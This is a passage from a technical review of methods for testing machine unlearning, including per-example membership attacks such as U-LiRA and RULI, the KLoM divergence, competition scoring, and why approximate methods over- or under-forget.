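The size of the effect is uncertain for several reasons. All results come from one random seed, and the GPT-2 forget sets contained only 100 items. Every phone-number canary had the same area code, so 484 appeared about a hundred times in training, always in emails that were later to be unlearned. Some of the extra leakage may come from this shared code rather than from rarity. PrivLeak also divides by the retrained model's AUC, which raises the score for groups where that AUC is low. On the email-domain data, the minority score without unlearning was 1.145. Since an AUC cannot exceed 1, the retrained model's AUC for that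 group was below 0.47.

Wei and colleagues propose reporting the worst PrivLeak score among the three forget sets, which would show a developer that emails with rare area codes are at greater risk. But each score is still an average over all the emails in a set, so it cannot show whether unlearning worked for the one person with an Allentown number.

### Worst-case forget sets

Another way to avoid depending on random forget sets is to search for the hardest one. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, give each training image i a selection weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and solve

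minimize over w:  Σ wᵢ · ℓ(θ(w); zᵢ) + γ‖w‖²

Here θ(w) is the model after unlearning the images selected by w, ℓ is its loss on image zᵢ, and the last term keeps the search stable. The algorithm alternates between unlearning the current selection and shifting weight towards images whose loss stays low. After about 20 rounds, the images with the largest weights form the worst-case forget set.

As with the low-loss images in *LoReUn*, a low loss on the worst-case images after unlearning does not prove that the method failed, because these images are easy for retrained models too. A CIFAR-10 classifier retrained without the worst-case 10% of the images labelled all of them correctly, while one retrained without a random 10% mislabelled 5.3% of the images left out. Test accuracy was 94.7% without the worst-case images and 94.4% without the random ones, so the worst-case images are redundant.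 They are quite unlike the highly memorized images that most methods struggle to remove.

The worst-case sets are still a useful test for over-forgetting. The table shows the average gap from retraining, in percentage points, over four measures: accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets, and the share of removed images that an attack classifies as never seen.

| Method | Random forget set | Worst-case forget set |
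|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 2.00 | 1.37 |
| Further training of the last layers only | 4.36 | 0.08 |
| SCRUB | 9.91 | 0.82 |
| Sparsity | 2.31 | 1.72 |
| Random relabelling | 4.38 | 24.88 |
| SalUn | 1.89 | 24.51 |

Of the nine methods in the study, SalUn came closest to retraining on random forget sets, but on the worst-case set it was more than 24 points away. Almost all of that gap came from the attack results. The attack labelled 96% of the removed images as never seen after SalUn but none after retraining, because the retrained model classified them all easily. A tester who assumed that a higher figure meant better forgetting would have reported a near-perfect result for SalUn.

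Forget-set accuracy would also have missed the problem. SalUn still labelled 99% of the worst-case images correctly, within one point of the retrained model. Accuracy measures only whether the correct label ranks first, so it does not reflect a large loss of confidence in that label.

Averages over runs can hide failures too. In ten runs on random forget sets, SCRUB mislabelled an average of 12.4% of the removed images, with a standard deviation of 19.8 points. Such a large spread means that some runs mislabelled far more images than the average, so the average does not describe a typical run.

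### When an average is enough

Averages need much less computation than tests of single items. Comparing forget-set accuracy takes one unlearned model and one retrained model, while Naderloui and colleagues trained 90 shadow models for their attack on CIFAR-10. Averages are also more precise. With 1,000 removed images and an accuracy of 60%, the sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points. A precise figure for a single image takes many runs, as with the memorization score.

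A developer can use averages to reject bad methods before running more detailed tests. If a method leaves the average far from the retrained level, it has missed the target for many items, and the developer can reject it without finding out which ones. A drop in test accuracy from 65% to 28% is also enough to reject a model.

Attacks that take little compute and detect too few items may also rank unlearning methods incorrectly, because they may underestimate leakage more for some methods than for others. Naderloui and colleagues compared the sparsity method with SCRUB on three Tiny-ImageNet forget sets, using both a population attack and RULI. RULI had a higher AUC against SCRUB on all three, which means that SCRUB leaked more. The population attack showed more leakage from SCRUB on only one set and more from sparsity on the other two.

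The population attack's AUCs for the two methods differed by less than 4 percentage points on every set. With 250 removed and 250 never-seen images, chance can shift an AUC by 2 or 3 points, so the reversed rankings may be noise. If they are, the attack was too weak to rank the two methods.

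## How is removal tested one example at a time?

A population attack applies one cutoff to every example, even though some examples are much easier than others for models that never trained on them. A per-example attack learns a separate rule for each example. The best-known per-example attack is U-LiRA. Hayes and colleagues adapted it from LiRA, a likelihood ratio attack that Nicholas Carlini and others designed for ordinary membership inference.

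### U-LiRA step by step

LiRA chooses between the hypothesis that a model's training data included the example and the hypothesis that it did not. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, comparing how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis gives the highest possible true positive rate at a given false positive rate. Ideally the evidence would be the model's full set of weights, but nobody can calculate the probability that training produces a particular set of weights. LiRA therefore represents each hypothesis by a sample of shadow models, and each model by a single number, its confidence in the correct label.

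U-LiRA changes the first hypothesis to "the example was in the training data and the developer then unlearned it". Testing one photograph takes six steps.

1. **Train shadow models with the photograph.** The tester draws random training sets that include it and trains a model on each.
2. **Unlearn the photograph** in each of these models, using the method under test.
3. **Train shadow models without the photograph**, on the same training sets minus that one image.
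4. **Rescale the confidence.** If a model gives the correct label a probability p, the tester records log(p / (1 − p)). This spreads out values that crowd together near 1, so that 99% becomes 4.6 and 99.9% becomes 6.9, and it makes the values closer to a bell curve.
5. **Fit two Gaussians**, one to the values from the unlearned models and one to the values from the models that never saw the photograph.
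6. **Take the likelihood ratio.** The tester queries the model under test, records its rescaled confidence o, and divides the height of the first curve at o by the height of the second.

U-LiRA treats the two hypotheses as equally likely beforehand, so a ratio of Λ gives a membership probability of Λ / (1 + Λ). It predicts that the photograph was in the training data if this probability is above one half.

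Suppose the unlearned models have a mean of 3 for the photograph and the others have a mean of 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model under test gives 2.5, which corresponds to a probability of 92%. This is 0.5 standard deviations from the first mean and 1.5 from the second, so

Λ = e^(−0.5²/2) / e^(−1.5²/2) = e^(−0.125 + 1.125) = e ≈ 2.7

and the membership probability is 2.7 / 3.7 = 0.73. The photograph was probably in the training data, but the evidence is not strong. If unlearning had worked perfectly, the two curves would coincide and every observation would give a probability of 0.5.

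A second photograph is harder to classify and has means of 1 and −1. An observation of 1 gives a membership probability of 0.88 for this photograph but only 0.12 for the first, because 1 is typical of models that were not trained on the first photograph. No single cutoff works well for both. The attack is right 84% of the time when each photograph has its own cutoff, halfway between its two means, and 74% of the time with the best shared cutoff, which is 1.

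At a low false positive rate, the rules differ mainly on one photograph. The table shows how often each rule detects a removed photograph when it wrongly flags never-seen photographs 1% of the time on average.

| Rule | First photograph | Second photograph | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared cutoff | 48% | 2% | 25% |
| Separate cutoffs | 37% | 37% | 37% |

A tester using the shared cutoff would conclude that unlearning had almost completely protected the second photograph, although it is just as exposed as the first.

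### Results on CIFAR-10

Repeating these steps separately for each image would require hundreds of training and unlearning runs per image. Hayes and colleagues reduced the computation by using each run for many images. They trained 256 classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. From each classifier they then unlearned 40 different forget sets of 200 images, all from one class, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. They used half of these as shadow models and half as targets for the attack. For each of the 5,000 images in the class, the shadow models included 128 that had unlearned the image and 128 that had never trained on it.

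The researchers compared U-LiRA with the strongest population attack they could find in earlier work. That attack trains a simple classifier on the target model's own outputs to separate half of the removed images from half of the never-seen ones, then tests it on the other halves. Learning from the target model gives the attack an advantage over U-LiRA, which learns only from other models.

Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with SCRUB or sparsity, the two most effective methods, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which looks close to guessing. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large, so if the population attack is right 54% of the time, U-LiRA is right 58% to 62% of the time. The two attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so a population attack may still be good enough for choosing between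 methods in this setting.

Hayes and colleagues also calculated each image's membership probability before and after unlearning, averaged over 100 target models. Most methods lowered it for a large share of the images, but every method raised it for some, so a removal request can leave a person more exposed. On images of two other classes, SCRUB similarly reduced the risk overall but left some images with probabilities far above one half.

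In practice, an observer may not know whether an image was removed, never used, or still in the retain set. Hayes and colleagues therefore tested a version of U-LiRA with three Gaussians, and its accuracy did not fall. Retained images were easy to recognise, and most errors came from confusing removed images with ones that were never used.

The classifiers in this experiment averaged only 73% test accuracy, because they trained on half the data and without data augmentation (random changes such as crops and flips). Such models tend to overfit, which makes membership inference easier, so the attack might work less well against a better classifier. Naderloui and colleagues later wrote their own version of U-LiRA and tested it on classifiers with at least 88% accuracy. On images from a single class, the attack's accuracy was 53.8% after SCRUB and 50.2% after sparsity.

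### When the Gaussians do not fit

U-LiRA assumes that the rescaled confidences follow a Gaussian, or bell curve. Hayes and colleagues constructed an artificial case where the unlearned models' values form two separate peaks, with nearly the same overall mean and variance as the single peak of the other models. The two fitted Gaussians are then almost identical, and U-LiRA is right only about 58% of the time. Accuracy rose to nearly 80% when they repeated the test with a kernel density estimate, which can follow any shape because it places a small smooth bump on each observation and adds the bumps together.

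The problem also occurred with a real CIFAR-10 image, whose values after unlearning were skewed, with a long tail. The Gaussian version was right 50.1% of the time and the density estimate 55.6%. A tester who used only the Gaussian version would have concluded that this image was perfectly removed. Hayes and colleagues add that anyone can give a model two-peaked outputs without retraining it, so a dishonest developer could do this to pass the test.

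A density estimate is not always the better choice. It needs more shadow models than a Gaussian, which has only two values to estimate.

### Separate tests for privacy and closeness to retraining

Naderloui and colleagues developed RULI, an attack that uses density estimates and tests privacy and efficacy separately, whereas U-LiRA combines them. The privacy test measures whether an outsider with access to the unlearned model can tell a removed image from one never used in training. The efficacy test measures whether a tester can tell the unlearned model's output on a removed image from the output of a model that never trained on that image.

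The tests need different reference models because unlearning a forget set can change a model's outputs on all images, including ones it was never trained on. RULI therefore uses three groups of shadow models for each image.

| Group | Trained on the image | Unlearned the image | Unlearned other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Held-out | No | No | Yes |
| Retrained | No | No | No |

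If o is the rescaled confidence that the tester observes, the two likelihood ratios are

privacy: Λ = p(o | unlearned) / p(o | held-out)

efficacy: Ψ = p(o | unlearned) / p(o | retrained).

Suppose an unlearning method lowers the model's confidence by the same amount on every image outside the retain set, and this makes its confidence on removed images match its confidence on never-seen ones. An outsider cannot tell the two kinds apart, so the method passes the privacy test. It fails the efficacy test because retrained models are more confident about both kinds.

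To check whether the distinction matters in practice, Naderloui and colleagues plotted the held-out and retrained distributions for 12 random images. For the sparsity method and two versions of gradient ascent, the distributions differed clearly on all 12. Naderloui and colleagues also criticise U-LiRA for using retrained models as its reference while querying an unlearned one. Hayes and colleagues' written algorithm does this, but in their CIFAR-10 experiment, the models that had not been trained on a given image had all unlearned other images. The experiment was therefore closer to RULI's privacy test than Naderloui and colleagues suggest.

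### Vulnerable images as canaries

RULI also tests vulnerable images instead of random ones. To find them, Naderloui and colleagues ran LiRA on ordinary trained models. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, LiRA identified 627 CIFAR-10 images, about 2.5% of the 25,000 tested, and 2,583 CIFAR-100 images. These images serve as canaries within a larger forget set.

Detection rates can also depend on which other images are in the forget set. The earlier rates of about 23% for GA+ and 9% for SCRUB came from a set that also contained protected images. When the set contained only vulnerable images, the rates were 6% and 5%. The rate for a combined gradient ascent and descent method instead rose, from 18% with the mixed set to 21% with vulnerable images alone. These figures come from single runs.

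The comparison is fair only if the removed and never-seen canaries are the same kind of image. Otherwise an attack could separate them by their content alone, without using the model. To check this, Naderloui and colleagues trained a classifier on image embeddings from a separate network. On CIFAR-10 it told the two groups apart only 52% of the time, so there was almost no difference in content for an attack to use.

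The next table shows privacy results on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs, and separates the effect of the attack from the effect of the images. "Detected" is the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

| Attack | Images tested | Sparsity: accuracy | Sparsity: detected | SCRUB: accuracy | SCRUB: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA | Random, one class | 50.2% | 0.5% | 53.8% | 1.1% |
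| RULI | Random, one class | 51.7% | 1.4% | 53.3% | 1.7% |
| U-LiRA | Vulnerable | 55.7% | 1.6% | 62.8% | 8.6% |
| RULI | Vulnerable | 54.4% | 1.4% | 65.5% | 11.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from the choice of images. For SCRUB, switching from random to vulnerable images raises U-LiRA's detection rate from 1.1% to 8.6%, and using RULI instead of U-LiRA on the vulnerable images raises the rate to 11.8%. For sparsity, U-LiRA does slightly better than RULI on the vulnerable images. A tester who already has U-LiRA would therefore gain more from testing vulnerable images than from changing the attack.

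The efficacy test reverses the ranking of the two methods. On the mixed set of vulnerable and protected images, it distinguished unlearned outputs from retrained ones 81.1% of the time for sparsity and 67.4% for SCRUB. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected 23.3% of the images for sparsity and 8.8% for SCRUB. Sparsity thus protects better against an outsider, so it suits someone who wants to keep their presence in the data secret. But it leaves a model that differs more from a retrained one, so an auditor who requires the model to behave as if it had never seen the data would prefer SCRUB.

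RULI also found much more leakage than a population attack on the same vulnerable images. Averaged over the unlearning methods, its detection rate at 1% false positives was about 12 times as high on CIFAR-10 and 9 times as high on CIFAR-100. With a vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, the population attack detected 1.0% of the canaries after SCRUB, while RULI detected 10.9%. Judged by the population attack alone, SCRUB would have seemed to remove every trace. In small language models, RULI detected up to 54% of memorized seven-token sequences after they were unlearned.

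The high rates do not depend on filling the forget set with unusual images. In the default CIFAR-10 setting, canaries made up about 55% of the forget set. When Naderloui and colleagues lowered this share to 5%, RULI still detected 8.7% of the canaries after SCRUB.

### What per-example attacks cost

RULI trains its shadow models in groups of three. In each group, one model retains a given target image, one unlearns it and one never trains on it. The main experiments use 90 shadow models, which gives 30 observations of each image in each of these three cases. Thirty observations are few for estimating a density, especially in the tails, which have the most effect at a false positive rate of 1%.

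Naderloui and colleagues estimate that using RULI to test 1,200 images with 30 unlearned shadow models each takes about 36 times as much computation as training one shadow model, compared with 270 times for U-LiRA. The RULI estimate appears to count 30 models, each needing 1.2 times the usual computation. Counting all 90 models would raise it to about 108 times, still less than half the U-LiRA estimate.

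Both attacks take far more compute than retraining the model once without the forget set, so a developer who has enough compute to test a single deletion this way could retrain instead. Per-example attacks are therefore mainly useful for judging an unlearning method on a small model before anyone relies on the method for a larger one.

### Measuring the distance from retraining

A tester can also measure the difference between unlearned and retrained models directly, without asking an attacker to guess. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, propose a measure called KLoM, short for "KL divergence of margins". The margin is the amount by which a classifier's score for the correct label exceeds its scores for the others. For an example x,

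KLoM(x) = Σ_b R_b(x) · log[R_b(x) / U_b(x)]

where R_b(x) is the share of retrained models whose margin on x falls in bin b, and U_b(x) is the share of unlearned models. The value is zero when the two distributions match. If half the retrained models fall in each of two bins, while 90% of the unlearned models fall in the first and 10% in the second, KLoM is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51.

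For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ, the exact divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². If we treat the models without the photograph as the retrained ones, both photographs in the U-LiRA example have a divergence of 2² / 2 = 2. They therefore have the same KLoM value even though their confidence levels differ.

Georgiev and colleagues use 100 retrained and 100 unlearned models and sort the margins into 20 bins. If a bin contains models from only one group, they replace the other group's zero with 0.00001, which limits the score to about 12. They calculate KLoM separately for each example in the forget, retain and validation sets, then report the 95th percentile and an average for each set.

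The 95th percentile can reveal failures that an average would obscure, but it can still miss a small number of bad cases. If the 95th percentile is 1 for a forget set of 1,000 images, up to 50 images may have higher values, and some may be at the maximum. A developer who has to answer individual deletion requests would need the full list of values, which is already produced when calculating the percentile.

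Georgiev and colleagues tested nine forget sets from CIFAR-10, some random and some made up of similar images, such as dogs facing the same way. By this measure, fine-tuning on the retain set, gradient ascent and SCRUB often did worse overall than leaving the original model unchanged.

### Why a ruined model can pass U-LiRA

Suppose an unlearning method destroys the classifier, so that it gives every image the same confidence. U-LiRA then can't distinguish removed images from never-seen ones. If it labels them all as removed, it is right about half of them, and this 50% accuracy is the same as the score for perfect unlearning. U-LiRA's accuracy is also 50% on a model that guesses at random, because such a model treats both kinds of image alike.

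KLoM catches both failures because its reference comes from working retrained models. These models give high margins to most images and low margins to a few, so a constant or random output will be far from the reference distribution for most images. RULI's efficacy test should catch both failures too, because it also uses retrained models as its reference.

Georgiev and colleagues showed that this can happen with a real method. They raised the learning rate of gradient ascent on CIFAR-10 until the model's validation accuracy had dropped by about 20%. U-LiRA's accuracy then fell almost to 50%, so the damaged model appeared to have unlearned nearly perfectly.

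This result is correct as a measure of privacy, since a model that gives everyone the same answer reveals nothing about whose data it was trained on. But the result doesn't show that the model resembles a retrained one. Hayes and colleagues treat accuracy on new data as a separate requirement, so U-LiRA avoids this problem if testers report that accuracy alongside the privacy result.

KLoM has drawbacks of its own. Its value depends on the bins and on the number that replaces zeros. It also describes an unlearning method over many runs, while U-LiRA gives a verdict on one particular model. A company that has released a single unlearned model could have a good KLoM score for its method and still have been unlucky with that model. (A later section covers how much results vary between random seeds.)

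### Scoring the 2023 unlearning competition

The largest use of per-example testing so far was a competition at NeurIPS 2023, a machine learning conference. The organisers gave participants a model that estimates age from photographs of faces and asked them to remove the photographs of some of its users. The competition attracted 1,121 teams, who made 1,923 submissions. Each method had to run in roughly a fifth of the time retraining takes.

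In the formal definition of unlearning, ε limits how much more likely any outcome can be after unlearning than after retraining. In *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues base their scoring on this definition and estimate a separate ε for each removed photograph. They note that two methods can have a similar overall ε but treat many individual photographs very differently.

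For each photograph, the organisers collect the rescaled confidence from N unlearned and N retrained models. They try many simple rules for telling the two groups apart. Some rules use one threshold and assign everything above it to one group. Others use two thresholds and assign everything between them to the group with the narrower distribution. Two thresholds help because some methods produce values that cluster around a sharp peak, and a single threshold cannot separate a narrow peak from a wide one with the same centre.

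Each rule has a false positive rate (FPR) and a false negative rate (FNR), and the definition of unlearning limits how low both can be. A rule with low error rates therefore implies a high ε:

ε = max{ log[(1 − δ − FPR) / FNR], log[(1 − δ − FNR) / FPR] }

Suppose a rule has a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, and δ is zero. The two terms are log(0.9/0.2) = 1.5 and log(0.8/0.1) = 2.1, and the estimate is the larger, 2.1. The organisers keep the highest estimate from all the rules, which comes from the strongest rule.

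They then sort the photographs' estimates into bins and average the resulting scores into one measure of forgetting quality, F. The final score also takes accuracy into account:

score = F × (retain accuracy of unlearned model / retain accuracy of retrained model) × (test accuracy of unlearned model / test accuracy of retrained model)

A method that forgets well but has 90% of the retrained model's accuracy on both sets has a final score equal to 81% of its F. A ruined model would do badly on every part of the score, including F, because its outputs are also easy to distinguish from a retrained model's.

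Like other averages, F is useful for ranking competition entries but does not tell any one user whether the method removed their photograph.

Triantafillou and colleagues report that the best entries scored higher than existing methods. The ranking of the leading methods also stayed stable under several variations of the scoring, including ones that need less computation.

### The search for cheaper tests

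Per-example attacks have become more common in research, but they have not replaced population attacks. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses a population attack that trains one shadow model and fits a single classifier to four features of each output, such as the loss and the highest confidence, to test membership. The paper uses only one shadow model to keep computation equal across the methods it compares, and repeats the test with five seeds. Repetition makes the result more stable, but the attack still applies the same rule to every image.

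Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning*, got very different results from U-LiRA and from accuracy. They used their own method to remove 5,000 images from a CIFAR-10 classifier. Afterwards, the model's accuracy on the removed images was within 0.2 percentage points of its accuracy on new images, but U-LiRA still had an AUC of 0.749, far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. That AUC was the best result of all the approximate methods in the comparison.

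One way to reduce the computation is to test many items in each run. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, divide the candidate data into small batches and choose half of them at random. They train a model on data that includes the chosen batches, unlearn those batches, and then use a test similar to LiRA to guess which batches were chosen. They may skip a guess when the test result is unclear. If the guesses are right more often than chance over several runs, they use a statistical argument to convert the number of correct guesses into a lower limit on ε.

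For two methods with mathematical guarantees, the limits were very small and did not contradict the guarantees. For methods without guarantees, including gradient ascent and fine-tuning on the retain set, the limits often exceeded 50 or 60. These values apply to whole forget sets, where small leaks from many batches add up, so they are not comparable with the competition's estimates for single photographs. The audit also assumes a powerful attacker who knows the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. It can disprove a developer's claim about a method, but a small limit does not prove the claim, and the audit does not show whether any one item was removed.

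In *SMI*, Sun and Wei (2026) try to avoid shadow models by examining the features that the unlearned model computes for the forget set and estimating what proportion look like those of never-seen data. This takes much less computation, but it gives only one proportion for the whole set, so it cannot show which examples the unlearning method failed to remove. Sun and Wei also give another reason to distrust a failed membership attack, arguing that unlearned examples occupy different positions in the feature space from never-seen ones. This cannot be true of exact retraining with a random forget set, where removed and never-seen examples are interchangeable, so the argument applies only to approximate methods.

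A tester with access to the model from before the removal can compare it with the unlearned one. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) uses such a comparison to check whether removed texts can be told apart from retained ones. It finds that none of eleven existing methods combines a clear audit signal with good forgetting, intact performance and resistance to membership attacks. The paper adds a training step that widens the difference between removed and retained texts, then hides that difference from ordinary users. An auditor could use this signal to confirm that the developer had processed a particular text. But because the developer creates the signal on purpose, it does not show that the model now treats the text as a model retrained without it would.

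Users can also test removal themselves by planting a hidden trigger in their data before training and checking whether it still works after the data is removed. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite evidence that a dishonest provider can game such tests. The method also works only for people who planted a trigger before training, which excludes most of those who later ask for deletion.

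## Why does one procedure forget some items too little and others too much?

A single run of unlearning can leave one photograph almost untouched and raise the loss on another far too much. Georgiev and colleagues attribute this to the "missing targets" problem. Unlearning should raise an example's loss only until it reaches its target, the value that retrained models would give, but a developer using an approximate method doesn't know that value. Examples also reach their targets at different times, and the developer has to stop the run for all of them at once.

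### Gradient ascent with one stopping point

Gradient ascent raises the loss on the removed examples, and nothing in the procedure slows it down near the target. A calculation for a classifier with two classes shows how large the problem can be. Let p be the model's probability for the correct label, and let s = log(p / (1 − p)), the rescaled confidence that U-LiRA uses. The loss is −log p, and its slope with respect to s is −(1 − p). Ascent therefore changes s at a rate of

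ds/dt = −(1 − p),

where t is the length of the run in arbitrary units. When p is 95%, s falls at a rate of 0.05. When p is 14%, it falls at 0.86, about 17 times as fast. An example with a very confident prediction hardly moves at first, then speeds up, and moves fastest after it has passed its target.

Suppose ascent acts separately on two photographs. The original model gives the correct label a probability of 95% for the first and 99% for the second, while retrained models give 14% and 50%. Solving the equation produces these probabilities:

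| Moment in the run | First photograph (target 14%) | Second photograph (target 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 95% | 99% |
| First photograph reaches its target | 14% | 98.7% |
| Second photograph reaches its target | practically 0% (loss of about 81) | 50% |

If the developer stops when the first photograph reaches its target, the second has barely changed. Waiting for the second to reach its target takes more than four times as long and pushes the first far past its own. In a real network the photographs share weights, and most methods also train on the retain set, which limits the damage. The calculation ignores both effects, so its exact figures do not apply to real runs.

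Ascent also raises the loss on every removed example, including those that retrained models still predict well. Georgiev and colleagues point out that the loss on a retained example may rise after retraining if the forget set contained similar examples, yet most methods are designed to keep that loss steady.

Fine-tuning on the retain set avoids gradient ascent, but a large network already fits that data closely. Further training may therefore barely change its predictions on the forget set, leaving those examples under-forgotten.

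Georgiev and colleagues tracked individual CIFAR-10 images while SCRUB was running. For each image, they fitted a bell curve to the outputs of retrained models and calculated how plausible the unlearned models' average output was under that curve. The unlearned models' outputs came close to those of the retrained models at different points in the run for different images. For many of the removed images, the outputs then moved away again as SCRUB continued.

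The best stopping point also depends on the kind of data. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's language model PaLM 2 on a small set of ordinary prompts and answers, plus 100 random strings and 100 invented personal facts. They then tried to remove each group separately by fine-tuning on the remaining data. After two passes, the losses on the random strings overlapped with those of models that had never seen them. The losses kept rising with more passes, and by the tenth, U-LiRA identified the strings as reliably as before unlearning. The losses on the personal facts moved slowly towards those of models that had never seen the facts, and after ten passes U-LiRA was still right nearly 80% of the time. If a developer had to remove both groups in one run, two passes would suit the strings but leave the facts under-forgotten. The experiment also shows that a method can over-forget without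 gradient ascent.

SCRUB+R, a version of SCRUB, includes a rule for choosing the stopping point. The developer saves checkpoints during the run, measures the error on new examples similar to the forget set, and returns to the checkpoint whose forget-set error is closest to that value. The error on new data is a sensible substitute for the missing target, but it is a single number for the whole set. If a model mislabels 20% of new images, the developer might return to a checkpoint that mislabels 40 of 200 removed images, but these need not be the same 40 that retrained models would mislabel. The rule also requires new examples that resemble the forget set, which may not exist when the request concerns an unusual record.

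### Does averaging over a batch protect vulnerable images?

Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging gradients is another cause. Unlearning methods usually process examples in small batches and update the weights with the average gradient of each batch. If a batch mixes strongly and weakly memorized images, the average may not change the model enough to remove the strongly memorized ones. They suggest this explains the higher detection rates they found when the forget set mixed vulnerable and protected images, but leave the question to future work.

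Their results only partly support the idea, because the rates were higher for the mixed set after GA+ and SCRUB but slightly lower after the method that combines ascent and descent.

Averaging is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in one pass through the forget set each image contributes its gradient once, whichever images share its batch. The protected images would have to have some other effect, such as moving the weights in a conflicting direction or making the average result look good enough for the developer to stop early. An experiment could separate these causes by changing only how the images are batched while keeping the forget set and the number of steps fixed.

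### Dropping each item at its target

If the problem is a missing target, one remedy is to find a target for each example and stop unlearning the example when it reaches that target. Hayes and colleagues tried this with the 100 random strings. They set each string's target to the average log-probability it received from models fine-tuned without the strings. (Log-probability is the negative of the loss, so it falls as the loss rises.) At each step of unlearning, they left out every string whose log-probability had already fallen to its target. They ended the run once they had dropped more than half of the strings, because continuing would have made most of them trivial to identify.

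The remedy failed. The loss on many dropped strings kept rising after the procedure stopped using them, and at the end U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time. That accuracy was lower than without the rule, but still far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The likely reason, according to Hayes and colleagues, is that the model was learning to give any random string a high loss. Updates for the strings still in the run therefore also affected those that had been dropped. Dropping an example stops the updates aimed at it but doesn't keep its loss from changing. The run also ended before some strings had reached their targets, so the attack could benefit both from strings that were forgotten too little and from strings that were forgotten too much.

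The paper's text describes the method as gradient ascent, but a figure caption describes it as fine-tuning on the retain set. The text is more plausible, because fine-tuning on the retain set doesn't use the examples being removed, so the procedure would have none to drop. Random strings may be an unusually difficult case for this remedy. They resemble each other more than they resemble ordinary text, so a model can easily learn to treat them all alike. The side effects might be weaker in a forget set of unrelated documents.

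### Oracle matching

Georgiev and colleagues keep every example being removed in the run and train the model towards that example's target instead of away from its label. They first tested this with oracle matching, which uses real targets from an "oracle", a model retrained without the forget set.

1. **Collect the targets.** Record the retrained model's scores for every class, on all the removed examples and on a random sample of the retained ones.
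2. **Measure the gap.** For each of these examples, calculate the squared difference between the current model's scores and the retrained model's.
3. **Fine-tune.** Change the weights to reduce this difference, and repeat for several passes.

If f(x; θ) stands for the scores that a model with weights θ gives example x, the procedure minimizes

Σₓ ‖f(x; θ) − f(x; retrained)‖².

The gradient of each term is proportional to the example's distance from its target, so it is zero at the target and reverses if the example overshoots. Examples generally stay forgotten because if an update for one pushes another off its target, the next pass pulls it back. Nothing pulled the dropped strings back. Examples still reach their targets at different speeds, so stopping early leaves some under-forgotten, but continuing longer rarely does harm.

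Georgiev and colleagues tested oracle matching on CIFAR-10 and on Living-17, a set of ImageNet photographs of 17 groups of animals. Oracle matching came close to the retrained models on removed, retained and new images, as measured by the 95th percentile of KLoM, and used less than 5% of the compute of full retraining. A model trained from scratch on the retain set needed more than 60% of the full training time to do as well on the removed images.

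Oracle matching was also easier to tune. SCRUB gave acceptable results only within a range of learning rates spanning less than a factor of ten, while oracle matching worked across a much wider range. The comparison favoured the older methods, because the researchers tuned each one separately for every forget set. For oracle matching, they fixed the learning rate after an initial search and varied only the length of the run and the number of retained images. A sample of about 4% of the data was enough for the model to match the retrained one on most retained images outside the sample too.

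Oracle matching needs a retrained model, which anyone who had it could use directly, so it is not an unlearning method in itself. But it shows that fine-tuning can quickly reach the right behaviour from the original weights if the targets are known. The problem with the older methods is therefore not that the original model is too far from a retrained one.

### Why the removed examples have to stay in the run

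A linear model allows a more exact analysis. Georgiev and colleagues fitted one with 400 weights to 100 artificial data points, then removed five. They used ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights, so that retraining has exactly one correct answer, θ*. If X is the matrix of all 100 inputs and η is the learning rate, the error after t steps of oracle matching is

θₜ − θ* = (I − 2ηXᵀX)ᵗ (θ_full − θ*),

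where θ_full is the original model and I is the identity matrix. With a suitable learning rate, each step shrinks the error in every direction that the 100 inputs cover.

When the researchers matched targets on the retained points only, the model made almost no progress. Less than 0.01% of the change that retraining requires lay in directions covered by the retained points, so training on them alone could not produce it. This result quantifies the problem with fine-tuning on the retain set. Combining gradient ascent on the removed points with descent on the retained points moved the model quickly towards the right answer at first, because the ascent pointed in roughly the right direction, but the model then overshot and diverged.

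The analysis also covers training in small random batches. In oracle matching, every example matches its own target at the correct weights, so all the individual gradients are zero and the choice of batch doesn't matter. In ordinary training on the retain set, the individual gradients are not all zero even at the best weights, so each batch moves the model slightly away from them. With a fixed learning rate, the expected squared error of oracle matching therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, t, while that of ordinary training cannot shrink faster than 1/t². However, ordinary training on the retain set was slightly faster with a strong penalty on large weights and no random batches.

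### Predicting the targets with datamodels

To make the method usable, Georgiev and colleagues replace the retrained model's scores with predictions. A datamodel is a formula that predicts a model's output on one example from the list of examples in its training set. The simplest kind is linear:

predicted output on x = β₀ + Σ βᵢ(x), summed over all training examples i in the set.

The coefficient βᵢ(x) estimates how much including example i raises the output on x. Datamodel matching uses these coefficients in four steps.

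1. **Train many models** on random halves of the training data and record their outputs on x.
2. **Fit the coefficients** by a regression that sets most of them to zero, since most training examples have little effect on x.
3. **Predict the target** by taking the original model's output on x and subtracting the coefficients of all the removed examples.
4. **Fine-tune towards the predictions**, exactly as in oracle matching, on the removed examples and a sample of retained ones.

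A developer could stop after the third step and correct the original model's outputs without changing its weights. But the developer would then have to keep the original model, which still contains the deleted data, and estimate new coefficients for every new input.

On the 95th percentile of KLoM, datamodel matching came close to full retraining and clearly beat the earlier methods. Its remaining errors were mostly in the tail of the retained and new images. KLoM is calculated per item, but the 95th percentile excludes the worst 5% of scores. The main CIFAR-10 comparison removed 100 similar images, so up to five of them could have scored much worse than the reported figure.

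### Influence between related items

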